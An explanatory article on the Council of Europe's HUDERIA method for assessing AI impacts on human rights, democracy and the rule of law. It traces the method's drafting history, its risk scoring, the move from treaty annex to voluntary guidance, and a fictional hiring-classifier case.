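# HUDERIA: the Council of Europe's human rights impact assessment method for AI

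## Origins and the Turing Institute's proposal, 2019 to 2021

HUDERIA is a method for assessing how an artificial intelligence system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and for deciding how to respond. The name stands for Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Impact Assessment. The Council of Europe issues it as voluntary guidance for public bodies and companies. The current edition, *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), consists of a general process, called the Methodology, and supporting lists of questions, called the Model.

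The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of European states, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg. It is not an EU body. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Committee of Ministers represents the governments of the member states, which numbered 47 in 2020, according to the website MediaLaws. The ministers set the mandates of specialist committees and later approve their work. Three committees have handled AI in turn: the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) from 2019 to 2021, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) from 2022 to 2025, and CDNET from 2026. The CAI adopted the HUDERIA Methodology in November 2024, and the Committee of Ministers approved it three months later.

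HUDERIA began under the Council of Europe's Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI). On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers told CAHAI to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. In the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), which it adopted that December, CAHAI concluded that voluntary and ethics-based schemes lack effective enforcement and are not enough on their own. It favoured a binding treaty together with non-binding instruments, and practical tools to help states and organisations comply, including a uniform model for assessing the impact of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CAHAI thought such a model could help member states apply the same standards in the same way, though it would have left each state to decide which tools to make compulsory.

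### From business and human rights to the 2021 outline

Human rights impact assessment predates the debate about AI and grew out of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 2011. Under these principles, states must protect human rights, companies must respect them, and people who suffer harm must have access to a remedy. Companies meet their responsibility through "due diligence", which means looking for actual and potential harm to people's rights, acting on what they find, tracking the results and reporting on them. An impact assessment is the first of these steps. The Danish Institute for Human Rights turned the idea into a working toolkit, and one of its advisers, Emil Lindblad Kernell, presented the method to CAHAI's Policy Development Group, according to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting.

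By then the group was writing its own outline. A provisional version of 21 May 2021, the Council of Europe's *Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment of AI systems* (2021), contains most of the reasoning. It found that existing AI checklists mostly took a broad ethical view and seldom covered the supply chain, consultation or complaints. General human rights assessments covered all three but had almost nothing on democracy or the rule of law.

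The drafters filled that second gap by using individual rights as "proxies". Democracy depends on people being able to gather in public, so a system that weakens freedom of assembly weakens democracy too. Their example is facial recognition at political rallies, which may keep people away because they fear being watched. An assessor would split each right into parts and check the system against each part. Freedom of thought, for instance, includes the rights not to reveal one's thoughts, not to be penalized for them and not to have them manipulated.

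This is workable, but the drafters noticed that small violations of individual rights could accompany a major threat to democratic institutions. An assessor who looks at each person's loss separately would then underestimate the damage. The drafters proposed considering whether the magnitude of certain violations could undermine institutions, but did not say how to measure that.

They also limited the assessment to adverse effects and left the question of whether benefits outweighed those effects for a separate, later judgement. Because a full assessment takes time and money, an organisation would carry one out only if a first screening showed a heightened risk.

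The revised outline, CAHAI-PDG(2021)05rev, became the brief for researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) summarises four aims for the model. It should combine human rights due diligence with the technical assessment of algorithms. It should follow the precautionary principle, so that a high risk that nobody can mitigate triggers action before harm occurs. The effort it demands should be proportionate to the risk. It should also offer a way to grade the likelihood and extent of risks, considering a system's purpose and setting, its technology, the organisations behind it, its stage of development and the views of people it may affect.

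The group suggested four steps for getting there:

1. Identify the rights that the system could harm, including the proxies for democracy and the rule of law.
2. Assess the effect on those rights, looking at the technology and at the social setting in which people use it.
3. Check that governance arrangements provide for mitigation, consultation, remedy, accountability and transparency.
4. Keep monitoring and evaluating as the system and its surroundings change.

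### HUDERAF and its first part

In the draft of May 2021, the group still called the assessment "HRDRIA". In the revised version it was called HUDERIA, and the name covered all four steps. Leslie and colleagues then built a larger structure, the Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework (HUDERAF), and kept the name HUDERIA for one of its four parts. The Council of Europe later returned to the wider use, applying the name HUDERIA to the whole method it adopted, which also has four elements. In a text from late 2021, "HUDERIA" may therefore mean either the whole framework or one part of it.

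The four parts of HUDERAF are a preliminary context-based risk analysis (PCRA), a stakeholder engagement process, the impact assessment proper, and an assurance case.

Before answering the PCRA, a questionnaire in two sections, the project team writes a summary of the system, its data and its intended use. The team also lists the people the system may affect, notes the rights at stake and records who is responsible for what.

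The first section concerns "risk factors", conditions that go with a higher chance of harm without necessarily causing it. Some, such as a history of discrimination in the sector, are outside the team's control, while others, such as the way the team labels its data, are within it. Each answer can trigger a prohibitive, major or moderate risk factor, and simple if-then rules automatically generate a report from the answers. If a team answers that vulnerable groups may suffer disproportionately from the system, the report lists a major risk factor, directs the team to questions of fairness in the impact assessment, and includes fairness as a goal for the assurance case. If the team cannot establish a legal basis for the system, the entry begins with the word "STOP". The team can also answer "Unsure", but for many questions it must then find out the answer before continuing.

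### The risk index number

In the second section, the team considers twenty possible harms, including humiliation, discrimination and loss of life. For each harm that could apply, it estimates how likely the harm is and how grave it would be in the worst case. Leslie and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 4 for both.

| Score | Gravity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderate or minor: no significant, lasting or temporary loss of dignity, autonomy or integrity | Unlikely |
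| 2 | Serious: temporary degradation of these, or harm to the information environment | Possible |
| 3 | Critical: significant and enduring degradation | Likely |
| 4 | Catastrophic: for example death, irreversible injury, loss of liberty or harm to the biosphere | Very likely |

A third score reflects the number of people the system would affect, directly or indirectly, if the project grew as far as its makers hope. Up to 10,000 people count for 0.5, up to 100,000 for 1, up to a million for 1.5, and more than a million for 2. The risk index number is a plain sum:

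severity = gravity + number of people affected

risk index number = severity + likelihood

The result ranges from 2.5 to 10 in steps of 0.5. A result of 5 or less means low risk, 5.5 or 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high.

Risk analysts more often multiply severity by likelihood. The Turing researchers add the scores because they take the categories to be roughly logarithmic. Each step up is a multiple of the step below, and adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the underlying quantities. Including the number of people affected alongside gravity also gives severity more weight than likelihood, in line with UN guidance that severity is the predominant factor in human rights risk.

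Two invented examples illustrate the calculation. The first is dispatch software for an ambulance service that covers 8,000 people. At worst, the software would send a crew too late to save a life, so gravity is 4. The number of people covered adds 0.5, which makes severity 4.5. The second is a music app with three million users that guesses personal details wrongly, which a user can correct in a minute. Gravity is 1 and the number of users adds 2, which makes severity 3.

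| Likelihood | Ambulance software: grave, few people | Music app: mild, many people |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely (1) | 5.5, moderate | 4, low |
| Possible (2) | 6.5, high | 5, low |
| Likely (3) | 7.5, high | 6, moderate |
| Very likely (4) | 8.5, very high | 7, high |

When the two failures are equally likely, the deadly one always scores 1.5 points higher, as a human rights lawyer would want. The order can reverse when the likelihoods differ. A delayed ambulance that is "possible" scores 6.5, while a music app nuisance that is "very likely" scores 7. One step of likelihood offsets one step of gravity, and the app's larger number of users makes up most of the remaining difference. Both scores fall in the high band, so the general recommendations would be the same, but a team that ranked its work by raw score would attend to the music app first.

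Under the formula, a catastrophic harm always scores at least 5.5, so it never counts as low risk, and a minor harm can never reach the very high band. But a harm one step below catastrophic can still count as low risk. In the sample report that accompanies the proposal, exposure to humiliation has a gravity of 3, which the scale describes as significant and enduring. With a headcount score of 1 and a likelihood of 1, it totals 5, or low risk. The headcount is also coarse, since one person and 10,000 people receive the same score. Every harm from a given system carries the same headcount, even if only a small minority of users would ever suffer it.

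In explaining the thresholds, Leslie and colleagues write that a serious harm which is likely, from a system affecting up to 10,000 people, is high risk, but their own formula gives 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate. Their grid of all possible results also leaves out severity 2, the value for a minor harm from a system that affects between 10,001 and 100,000 people. Neither error changes the method, but the first occurs in a passage meant to show that it treats borderline cases cautiously.

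The scores mostly determine how much scrutiny is needed. For a very high score, the team must consult experts and stakeholders on whether it can reduce the risk to a tolerable level or whether the risk is unacceptable. The highest score among all the harms then determines the general approach for the whole project. A high or very high score calls for full diligence and close involvement of the people affected. For a moderate or low score, a more targeted approach may be enough, once experts and stakeholders have agreed. For systems that could affect more than 100,000 people for a decade or longer, the researchers add an oversight board and a complete human rights impact assessment of the business, unless every relevant harm is unlikely.

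The Turing Institute's researchers told CAHAI that finding a metric had been "a thorny endeavour", and asked its members to look closely at the section on scoring. They had considered building the score from the risk factors in the first section instead, and thought this might still be an attractive option. They also insisted that the score was provisional, a guide to how much work should follow.

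### Engagement, assessment and assurance

The second part, stakeholder engagement, is supposed to correct the team's first guesses. The team works out which groups have most at stake and least influence, considers how its own background may affect its judgement, sets an objective, chooses a method to match and then reports back. The possible objectives, from lowest to highest, are to inform people, consult them, partner with them and empower them to make decisions. A team cannot claim a higher level while using only methods from a lower one, so a newsletter does not count as partnership. Leslie and colleagues acknowledge that short deadlines and small budgets may prevent the engagement that a risk requires. They ask teams to put the affected people first and to record the reasons for any compromise, which relies heavily on the team's good faith.

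In the 2021 scheme, HUDERIA is the impact assessment itself, in which the team reviews the same twenty harms with the people who might suffer them. The questions are now open-ended. Participants ask how, if at all, a system could restrict people's choices and how else it might harm their freedom, rather than estimating how likely such a restriction is.

The team then judges severity again, using three measures the researchers take from the UN Guiding Principles: scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and remediability (how far those people can return to their earlier situation). The risk index number did not count remediability separately. Likelihood, which could rank a trivial harm above a deadly one in the screening, now drops out or becomes secondary. The music app would therefore no longer rank above the ambulance software, provided the team reached this stage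 and did the work properly. The team also examines scope more closely. In the researchers' example, an insurer's model underestimates chronic illness in one racial group because the training data contain too few of its members, so the number of people harmed is much smaller than the number the model scores.

The team deals with the most severe harms first, but it has to deal with all of them. It tries first to avoid a harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position, and last to compensate them. The team and the affected people write the plan together, with named responsibilities, a commitment of time and money, and a way for people to complain. They return to the assessment whenever the system or its surroundings change.

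The last part, the assurance case, comes from industries such as aviation and energy, where a manufacturer has to convince others that a product is safe. It is a structured argument with three levels. The top level is a goal, such as a system being explainable. The second consists of claims about the system or the project that together would establish the goal, and the third is the evidence for each claim. For example, a team might claim that it compared a simple decision tree with less interpretable models and found no gain in accuracy that would justify the loss of clarity. An auditor could then ask for the test results.

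Leslie and colleagues suggest starting from five groups of goals: safety, accountability, fairness, explainability, and the quality, integrity and protection of data. Evidence can fit this structure and still be weak. In their example, a team claims that a community approved its design because it posted the plans to residents, allowed them a week to object and treated silence as consent. The claim has support on paper, but a regulator who knows how the team obtained that support may well reject it.

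CAHAI's feasibility study had listed independence among the principles that practical mechanisms might have to meet, meaning that an independent party should conduct or oversee them. Under the proposal, though, the project team itself answers the questionnaire, scores the harms, picks the engagement method and writes the argument in its own favour. Outsiders can challenge the result, but the framework creates no body with a duty to do so.

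The researchers submitted the framework in September 2021. Its stated purpose was to help organisations comply with the binding treaty on AI that CAHAI was then preparing, so it was not designed to stand alone. They left policy decisions, such as which uses to prohibit, to the Council of Europe. They also apologised for the framework's length of more than 300 pages and suggested turning the templates into a single digital platform. Under a treaty with enforceable duties, a regulator could have demanded the assurance case and tested it, so the researchers could reasonably leave that to others. The Council opened a treaty, the Framework Convention, for signature in 2024, but HUDERIA was by then no longer a binding part of the plan.

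## From planned treaty annex to voluntary guidance, 2021 to 2024

The Turing Institute's researchers had left enforcement to the future treaty. In *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights*, two non-profit organisations, Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), explained to CAHAI why enforcement mattered so much. The paper is undated, but it is addressed to CAHAI and cites an article of 5 October 2021, so it probably dates from the last months of that year. It responds to CAHAI's feasibility study and does not cite the Turing Institute's proposal.

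The two organisations took their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. On his account, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. An impact assessment supplies only the explanation. If a company writes one and nobody outside can act on it, the company answers to no one, and the document may even help it to defend a harmful product. Data & Society and ECNL therefore recommended that the Council of Europe:

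- make assessments compulsory in its future legal instruments and define the events that trigger one;
- require developers and users of AI systems to submit them to a public body that can approve a product or ask for changes;
- place the results in public registers, with no exemption for criminal justice, border control or national security;
- keep assessors independent of the developer and give them access to design specifications and training data;
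- give vulnerable groups real power over decisions, such as votes or a veto, and let civil society organisations contest the findings.

They accepted that some developers would assess their own systems, provided these developers showed relevant expertise, worked with outside organisations and submitted the result to the public body. They also saw a problem with any screening stage, because it sorts systems by their risk to human rights, which the full assessment is meant to determine.

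Data & Society and ECNL could cite wide support for assessments. In CAHAI's public consultation, 81% of respondents selected impact assessments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, while 70% selected audits and 51% selected certification and quality labels. Respondents could evidently select several mechanisms, so the 81% figure does not measure how many wanted assessments to be compulsory or open to outside review. ECNL had encouraged civil society organisations to take part, and they sent the largest share of submissions, 31%, compared with 19% from businesses.

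### A method with legal force

The first draft of the treaty would have met some of these demands. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the CAI, proposed the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 30 June. Under Article 11, each state that joined the treaty would have adopted a method for assessing AI systems, following a model in the appendix.

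Legal duties depended on the results. If the method showed that a system posed a significant risk, Article 12 obliged states to make its providers and users take preventive measures and keep records. For an unacceptable risk, Article 13 required states to provide for a ban or moratorium as a last resort. Article 18 tasked independent national authorities with supervising the assessments. The appendix contained only the words "Under development".

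Those who then commented on the draft agreed little on how much the treaty should prescribe. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Japan doubted that states could implement the provisions on the method, bans and supervisory authorities. Sweden asked whether anyone had analysed the administrative burden. Microsoft endorsed impact assessments, but wanted the treaty to state what organisations should achieve and let them decide how. Türkiye found the draft too general for a binding instrument. It wanted CAHAI's more detailed work back in the text, and assumed that the appendix would contain HUDERIA.

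ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, called the still unwritten method the "crucial leverage point" for implementing the treaty. It warned the CAI against leaving too many controversies to a technical document. If the states later dropped the appendix, they would also drop any duties they had placed there, a further risk that ALLAI did not spell out.

In January 2023, Statewatch published a confidential draft of the method by the Council of Europe's Secretariat in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of documents from the negotiations. The draft is undated but was probably written between July and early November 2022. The appendix was still empty on 30 June 2022, and the CAI heard an outline of the method in September. The draft still describes the annex as the chosen place for the method, but the CAI's Bureau, a small group of members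 that prepares its work, opposed an annex at a meeting on 4 November. The Council of Europe's *Agenda* (2022) for that meeting lists a working document on HUDERIA, which may be this draft.

The draft has five parts: COBRA (the new name for the Turing Institute's PCRA), stakeholder engagement, the impact assessment, a mitigation plan with access to remedies, and repeated review for as long as the system is in use. States can define the details of most parts if they respect certain basic principles.

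COBRA's main principle was a test for "significant levels of risk". A system could pose such a risk if people used its output in a listed field, such as health care, policing, the courts or elections, and used it to shape laws and policies, to make or inform decisions that affect people's rights, or to replace a human in tasks whose results affect those rights. Software that ranks asylum claims would meet the test whatever technique it used, because immigration is on the list and the ranking informs a decision about someone's rights. The team would then have to begin stakeholder engagement.

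States also had to consider the scale, scope and likelihood of each harm, but they could choose how to combine them, in numbers or in words. The Turing Institute's risk index number was therefore no longer part of the method. Neither was the assurance case, although the draft still refers to "assurance practices" in general. Both were removed while the method was still supposed to be part of a treaty, so the later decision to make HUDERIA voluntary does not explain their removal. Letting states choose the formula also weakened the uniform approach promised in the draft, since two states could rate the same harm from the same system differently.

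### Three tiers instead of an annex

The Bureau changed the plan at its meeting in Venice on 4 November 2022. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2022), its members agreed that the method should be a separate document supporting the treaty, and proposed three tiers:

1. The treaty would contain a general duty to carry out an assessment with certain steps.
2. A non-binding methodology would guide states in fulfilling that duty.
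3. A model would offer a practical way of applying the methodology. This, too, would be non-binding.

Schneider presented the plan to the whole committee in the Council of Europe's *Proposal regarding the examination of issues relating to risk and impact assessment* (2022). He proposed negotiating the treaty and HUDERIA separately because both were complex and important. The treaty talks were to finish by 15 November 2023, and the work on HUDERIA by the end of 2024.

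He also offered two options for the method's status. The Committee of Ministers could issue it as a recommendation, which would bind the Council's member states politically but not legally. The ministers would then have to adopt every revision. Alternatively, the CAI could adopt the method, which would carry less weight but make revision easier.

Ease of revision had also been the reason for choosing an appendix. Under the Zero Draft, the states party to the treaty could have revised the appendix by unanimous agreement, and the new version would have taken effect 30 days after they notified the Secretary General. Schneider's second option also required every member state to agree. The need for regular updates is therefore a weak explanation for removing the method from the treaty.

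The CAI accepted a stand-alone, non-binding instrument at its meeting of 11 to 13 January 2023 and postponed the choice of status. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) does not mention the three tiers, but the Secretariat worked on the basis that the committee had agreed to them. Vadim Pak, the committee's legal adviser, said in his presentation *Introducing the HUDERIA* that the Committee of Ministers had asked the CAI for a "legally non-binding methodology". By the 2024 pilot, the CAI was therefore working under a mandate to produce voluntary guidance.

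The official papers name Schneider and the Bureau as the source of the proposal, but do not record which governments wanted it. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the January meeting mentions only an "exchange of views". The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which attended, gives more detail in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. Several delegations complained that nobody had made clear who would carry out the assessments or how widely they would apply. Slovakia argued that making companies use the tool would be problematic and might reduce uptake. Business representatives worried about conflicts with the EU AI Act, which was still under negotiation. The European Commission also wanted the tool to align with the Act, according to MLex's headline, *EU Commission seeks alignment of AI treaty's risk methodology with AI Act*.

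Some delegations had already urged caution about binding provisions at the September 2022 session, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023). They feared the treaty would burden innovation, and some wanted it to focus on public authorities. Delegations from outside Europe asked for a text that reflected more than a European point of view. These are all plausible motives for making the method voluntary, but none of the papers links them directly to the Bureau's decision.

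More evidence may be hard to find, because governments negotiated the treaty text in a closed drafting group. Statewatch, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the United States requested the closed format to keep countries' positions from becoming public. In January 2023 several civil society organisations asked to join the group or at least observe it. Four member states supported closer observation, but the committee kept its earlier decision and offered observers the chance to comment between drafting sessions.

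### What Article 16 requires

The Framework Convention, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024, contains the first tier. Article 16, the only article in Chapter V, covers risk and impact management. It requires each state in the treaty to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of a system's context and intended use, and of how severe and probable its effects are. They must apply throughout the system's life and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, states must also consider the views of people whose rights are at stake and require testing before first use.

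The treaty kept the Zero Draft's duty to have a process but dropped the common method. Its provision on bans is also weaker. The Zero Draft would have made states provide for the possibility of a ban, whereas Article 16 requires them to assess whether they need one for uses they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For private companies not acting on behalf of public authorities, a state can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". This choice is compatible with the position Slovakia had taken on HUDERIA.

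### The pilot and the final revision

Meanwhile, the Secretariat had invited governments to try out the method. Andorra, Moldova, the Netherlands, Ukraine, Canada, Israel and Japan volunteered. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) on the CAI's September session describes the programme, which the Turing Institute's team presented to the committee. In June and July 2024, multidisciplinary teams from the seven states attended a one-hour introduction, four three-hour online workshops and a feedback session. Five states brought their own AI systems, existing or under development, and the Turing Institute supplied an invented case for the other two.

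Twelve hours of workshops were enough to find out whether officials could follow the instructions, which terms confused them and where the method overlapped with standards they already used. Finding this out was much of the pilot's purpose, and the Secretariat and the Turing Institute revised the draft in response. The pilot could not establish whether HUDERIA prevents harm, because that would require following systems into use, checking whether the predicted harms occurred and comparing the results with those of another method. A few weeks was also too short to test the repeated reviews that are supposed to continue until a system goes out of service.

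The participants had also volunteered, and the method's designers helped collect their feedback. The meeting report does not identify the systems or give the teams' conclusions about them, so outsiders cannot check how well the analysis worked in any one case. Japan's participation is still informative because it was willing to try a voluntary method two years after doubting that a binding duty to adopt one was feasible.

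The committee supported the revised draft in September but found it too hard to use. It asked for a core text of at most 20 to 25 pages, with the details in appendices for specialists. It also asked for a clearer description of how to calibrate risk, a list of rights that suited states outside Europe, better guidance on when a change should trigger a new review, and a section on remedies that matched the treaty.

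Two of its requests affected more than readability. It asked that teams address the "zero" question of whether to proceed with the project at all, given the assessment's findings. It also asked that the project summary report, which brings the findings together, be moved from the core text to an appendix, leaving only a brief description of what to document in the core. An outside reviewer would probably ask for that report first, so the move matters for accountability, although Article 16 separately requires states to ensure documentation.

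On 28 November 2024 the CAI adopted the Methodology as a "legally non-binding sui generis tool", according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) on the November session. "Sui generis" means in a class of its own, so the text is not a formal recommendation to member states. The CAI asked the Committee of Ministers to take note of the Methodology and left the Model for 2025.

### From requirements to suggestions

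The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) keeps much of the draft annex's structure but changes the force of almost every part.

| Subject | Draft annex, 2022 | Adopted Methodology, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal role | Model for the method that each state must adopt | Guidance with no legal effect |
| Structure | Five parts; states define the details within set principles | Four elements; users may reorder them or apply only some |
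| First look at risk | Scale, scope and likelihood must count | Scale, scope, reversibility and probability inform the analysis |
| Consultation | Five activities, in proportion to the risk | A proposed approach to engagement "as appropriate" |
| Mitigation | A plan is required, and the team must address all potential harms | "Possible steps" towards mitigation and remedies |
| Review | Required at intervals until the system goes out of use | Part of the possible steps on mitigation |

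The largest change is in who may depart from the method. The draft annex gave that discretion to states, which could then have set fixed rules for ministries and companies, while the adopted text gives it to every user. Unless national law provides otherwise, a company may leave out consultation and still have used HUDERIA in part.

The Council of Europe also states that the Methodology is not an aid to interpreting the Framework Convention, even though the document's mandate was to support the treaty's implementation. A critic therefore cannot rely on a government's failure to follow HUDERIA to argue that it has breached Article 16.

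The final text improves on the draft in some respects. The draft left reversibility until the full assessment, so a permanent harm and a temporary one could look alike in the initial screening. The adopted version includes reversibility from the start. It also has users consider early on whether AI is a suitable solution to the problem. It is addressed directly to companies and public bodies, so they can use it without waiting for their government to design a national version.

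HUDERIA, however, falls well short of the 2021 recommendations. It has no legal effect, so it cannot compel anyone to submit an assessment, publish it, hire independent assessors or accept a veto from the people affected. Article 26 of the treaty partly makes up for this by requiring states to have independent and impartial mechanisms for overseeing compliance. A government could use these provisions to make assessments compulsory and empower a regulator to demand changes, as Data & Society and ECNL wanted, but the treaty does not require it to go that far.

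The two organisations had also called for pilots in different sectors and for research into how assessments affect developers, regulators and marginalised groups. The 2024 programme was a small step towards this. Schneider had also proposed consulting a wide range of stakeholders, but the pilot is the only source of feedback from outside the committee mentioned in the September 2024 report.

One of the Council of Europe's two main reasons for keeping the method flexible was national discretion. In the Council of Europe's account of the September session, the Secretariat and the Turing Institute's team argued that national authorities know their own political, social and technological circumstances best and should therefore have a "margin of appreciation", a term from the case law of the European Court of Human Rights for the latitude it allows governments. This is a good reason to let states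 settle the details, but it does not explain why the whole method had to be optional. The confidential draft had already given the same reason and combined it with binding principles.

The other reason was compatibility with existing practice. Organisations already follow technical standards, and the adopted text is meant to work alongside them. It names the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under the EU AI Act. A second compulsory procedure could have duplicated work. Article 19 of the Zero Draft would have partly addressed this for EU countries by having them apply EU rules in their dealings with one another. The compatibility argument is stronger for companies that operate on several continents, and for governments outside the EU that had their own methods and might have hesitated to join a treaty that replaced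 them.

Slovakia's point about uptake also favours a voluntary tool, but it applies only to organisations that are willing to assess their systems. Data & Society and ECNL were more worried about organisations that might do so only when it was convenient or safe for them. A voluntary method cannot require those organisations to carry out an assessment, however easy it is to use.

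## How the adopted Methodology works

HUDERIA has four elements: the context-based risk analysis (COBRA), the stakeholder engagement process (SEP), the risk and impact assessment, and the mitigation plan, which includes repeated review. The Council of Europe calls it "logical" to begin with COBRA, but users may change the order or apply only some of the elements.

An invented case can illustrate each element. It expands a one-line example from the Council of Europe, in which a regional employment agency uses a machine-learning classifier to filter and rank about 10,000 applicants a year for short-term public-sector contracts. All further details are fictional. The agency trained the classifier on six years of its own shortlisting decisions, in which staff tended to pass over people with gaps in their work history, many of whom had been ill or had cared for a relative. Staff now read only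 the top half of the ranking. In a trial run on last year's applications, 900 of the 1,000 applicants with a gap of more than a year (90%) ranked in the bottom half, compared with about 46% of everyone else.

### COBRA

COBRA starts with scoping, in which the team describes the system's purpose, main components, data and degree of human intervention. The team also identifies the people who may be affected, makes a first list of possible harms and records who is responsible for what. At the agency, staff can overrule the ranking only for applications they read, so human intervention covers half the applicants.

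The team then looks for risk factors in three contexts:

- The application context includes the sector, the law, the intended purpose and any history of discrimination. The agency controls access to public jobs and has a record of passing over people with gaps.
- The design and development context includes the data, the model and its known limitations. The classifier learned from the agency's past decisions, so it learned the same preference.
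- The deployment context includes staff training, privacy safeguards and protection against unintended uses. Overworked staff may treat the ranking as final, and a manager may later apply it to permanent posts.

The Council of Europe has since published question lists for all three contexts.

The next step is mapping. For each area of concern and each affected group, the team describes the possible impact and makes a first estimate of its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The agency would record possible harms, namely discrimination against carers and people who have been ill, and loss of privacy if a gap reveals an illness. It would also record benefits such as faster replies, because a system can distribute them unfairly.

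The last step is triage, which has three main outcomes. If the system is unlikely to affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, the team can stop. If its use is incompatible with them, the team can also stop, because the system will not be built or deployed. If the possible impacts are serious, the team goes on to some or all of the other elements.

The team can also stop if the impacts are "insignificant or unlikely". Read literally, the "or" means a team can screen out a grave harm just because it is unlikely. A catastrophic harm never counted as low risk under the 2021 risk index number, so the adopted wording is more permissive on this point.

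To decide whether the system should exist at all, the team considers the "zero questions":

- Is AI appropriate for the problem, or would existing tools and processes do better?
- How far will the system meet the needs of the organisation using it?
- Will its effects be equitable across groups?
- Are the data good and representative enough?
- Are there enough people and resources to manage the risks?
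- Could someone misuse the system or apply it beyond its purpose?

CAHAI had left the weighing of benefits against harms for a separate, later judgement. In the adopted version it is part of triage, and the team also considers the "marginal risk" that AI adds to the current situation. Even if the agency's staff were already biased against applicants with gaps, the classifier could add risk because it applies a single preference to everyone. Staff members differed, so an applicant whom one of them passed over might have impressed a colleague. A plain eligibility check might also save much of the time the classifier saves, without ranking anybody.

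### Stakeholder engagement

Stakeholder engagement brings the views of potentially affected people into the assessment. Running it at all is a decision for the user, and the Council of Europe describes its five steps as illustrative:

1. The team identifies the groups that may be affected or may affect the system. It pays particular attention to people who face disproportionate risk, are especially vulnerable or have little influence over the design. At the agency, these include carers and people returning to work after an illness.
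2. In a "positionality reflection", team members consider how their own background, training and institution affect what they notice. If everyone on the agency's team has had an unbroken career, they may see a gap as a neutral sign of lower commitment, and they should look for someone who can correct them.
3. The team sets objectives, so that participants know why it is consulting them. The agency might want to learn why people have gaps and whether the application form lets them explain.
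4. It chooses a method that suits the participants, given the findings from COBRA and limits on time and money. An online survey would miss applicants with poor internet access, so the agency might hold meetings at its local offices too.
5. It carries out the engagement and documents it.

Five criteria can guide this work. Engagement means involving affected people meaningfully at the relevant stages, and equality means including people with different needs without discrimination. Empowerment covers accessibility and any training people need to take part. Transparency means that the team regularly shares clear information and, where appropriate, publishes its findings and plans. Accountability means that the organisation makes particular people or units responsible for carrying out and monitoring the mitigation measures.

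In the usual order, triage happens before the team has to consult anyone outside it. If the agency underestimates the harm to carers at that stage, it may never have the conversation in which carers would have corrected it. The Methodology allows teams to reorder the elements, so a team can avoid this by speaking to a few affected people before triage.

### Risk and impact assessment

The full assessment may be needed only for systems that pose significant risks. The team first explores how each harm could occur, including harms that COBRA missed. It then rates the four variables again with better information.

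Scale is the seriousness of the harm. The team asks who would suffer most from it, since the same event can affect people differently. Losing a four-month contract may disappoint an applicant with savings, but it may take away a carer's only chance to return to work.

Scope covers how many people the system affects and how long the effects last. The team also considers a group's "level of exposure", the proportion of its members that the system harms. The agency's classifier leaves unread the applications of 900 people with gaps, who make up 9% of all applicants but 90% of those with gaps. Scope also includes cumulative effects. If neighbouring agencies buy the same classifier, a person one agency ranks low will probably rank low at the others.

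Reversibility is how fully people can return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one, and how much effort that takes. The agency can reconsider an application, but it cannot give someone a contract that has already ended. Probability is how likely the harm is, which the team can judge from numbers, expert opinion or knowledge of the context. The trial run is fairly strong evidence of this likelihood, although this year's applicants may differ from last year's.

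### Mitigation plan

The team maps how the harms relate to one another and prioritizes them by severity and probability, particularly where delay would make a harm harder to reverse. The agency's contracts are short, so a six-month complaints procedure would often finish too late.

For each harm, the team can follow a "mitigation hierarchy" that keeps the 2021 proposal's order of preference: avoid, mitigate, restore, compensate. Compensation is for cases where the other options are neither possible nor effective. Before launch, the team mostly chooses between avoiding and mitigating the harm, while after launch it may need several options at once.

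The results fit into a four-column table suggested in the Methodology. The agency's entries might be:

| Area of concern | Possible harm | Result of assessment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Staff never read applications from people with gaps | Serious, likely, partly reversible | Avoid: retrain without employment dates and repeat the trial |
| Non-discrimination | Other data still reveal the gaps | Serious, possible, partly reversible | Mitigate: staff read a random sample from the lower half each month |
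| Privacy | The ranking reveals an illness to staff | Moderate, unlikely, hard to reverse | Avoid: hide the reasons for gaps from staff |
| Non-discrimination | A person has already lost a contract unfairly | Serious, has occurred | Restore: offer an equivalent contract. Compensate if none exists |

The plan should also assign responsibilities and, where appropriate, explain how affected people can seek a remedy. National and international law determine which legal remedies are available, but an organisation can add its own. Because applicants often cannot tell that a classifier ranked them, the team considers what information they would need to challenge a decision. The agency could tell every rejected applicant that it used a classifier, whether a person read the application, and how to request a review. The team can also return to the zero questions at this stage. If the retrained classifier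 still ranks carers low, the agency may decide to have people read all the applications instead.

### Iterative review

An assessment made before launch gradually goes out of date. The Methodology therefore provides for a plan to monitor and reassess the system in each phase until it is retired, and it describes two kinds of change that may call for a review.

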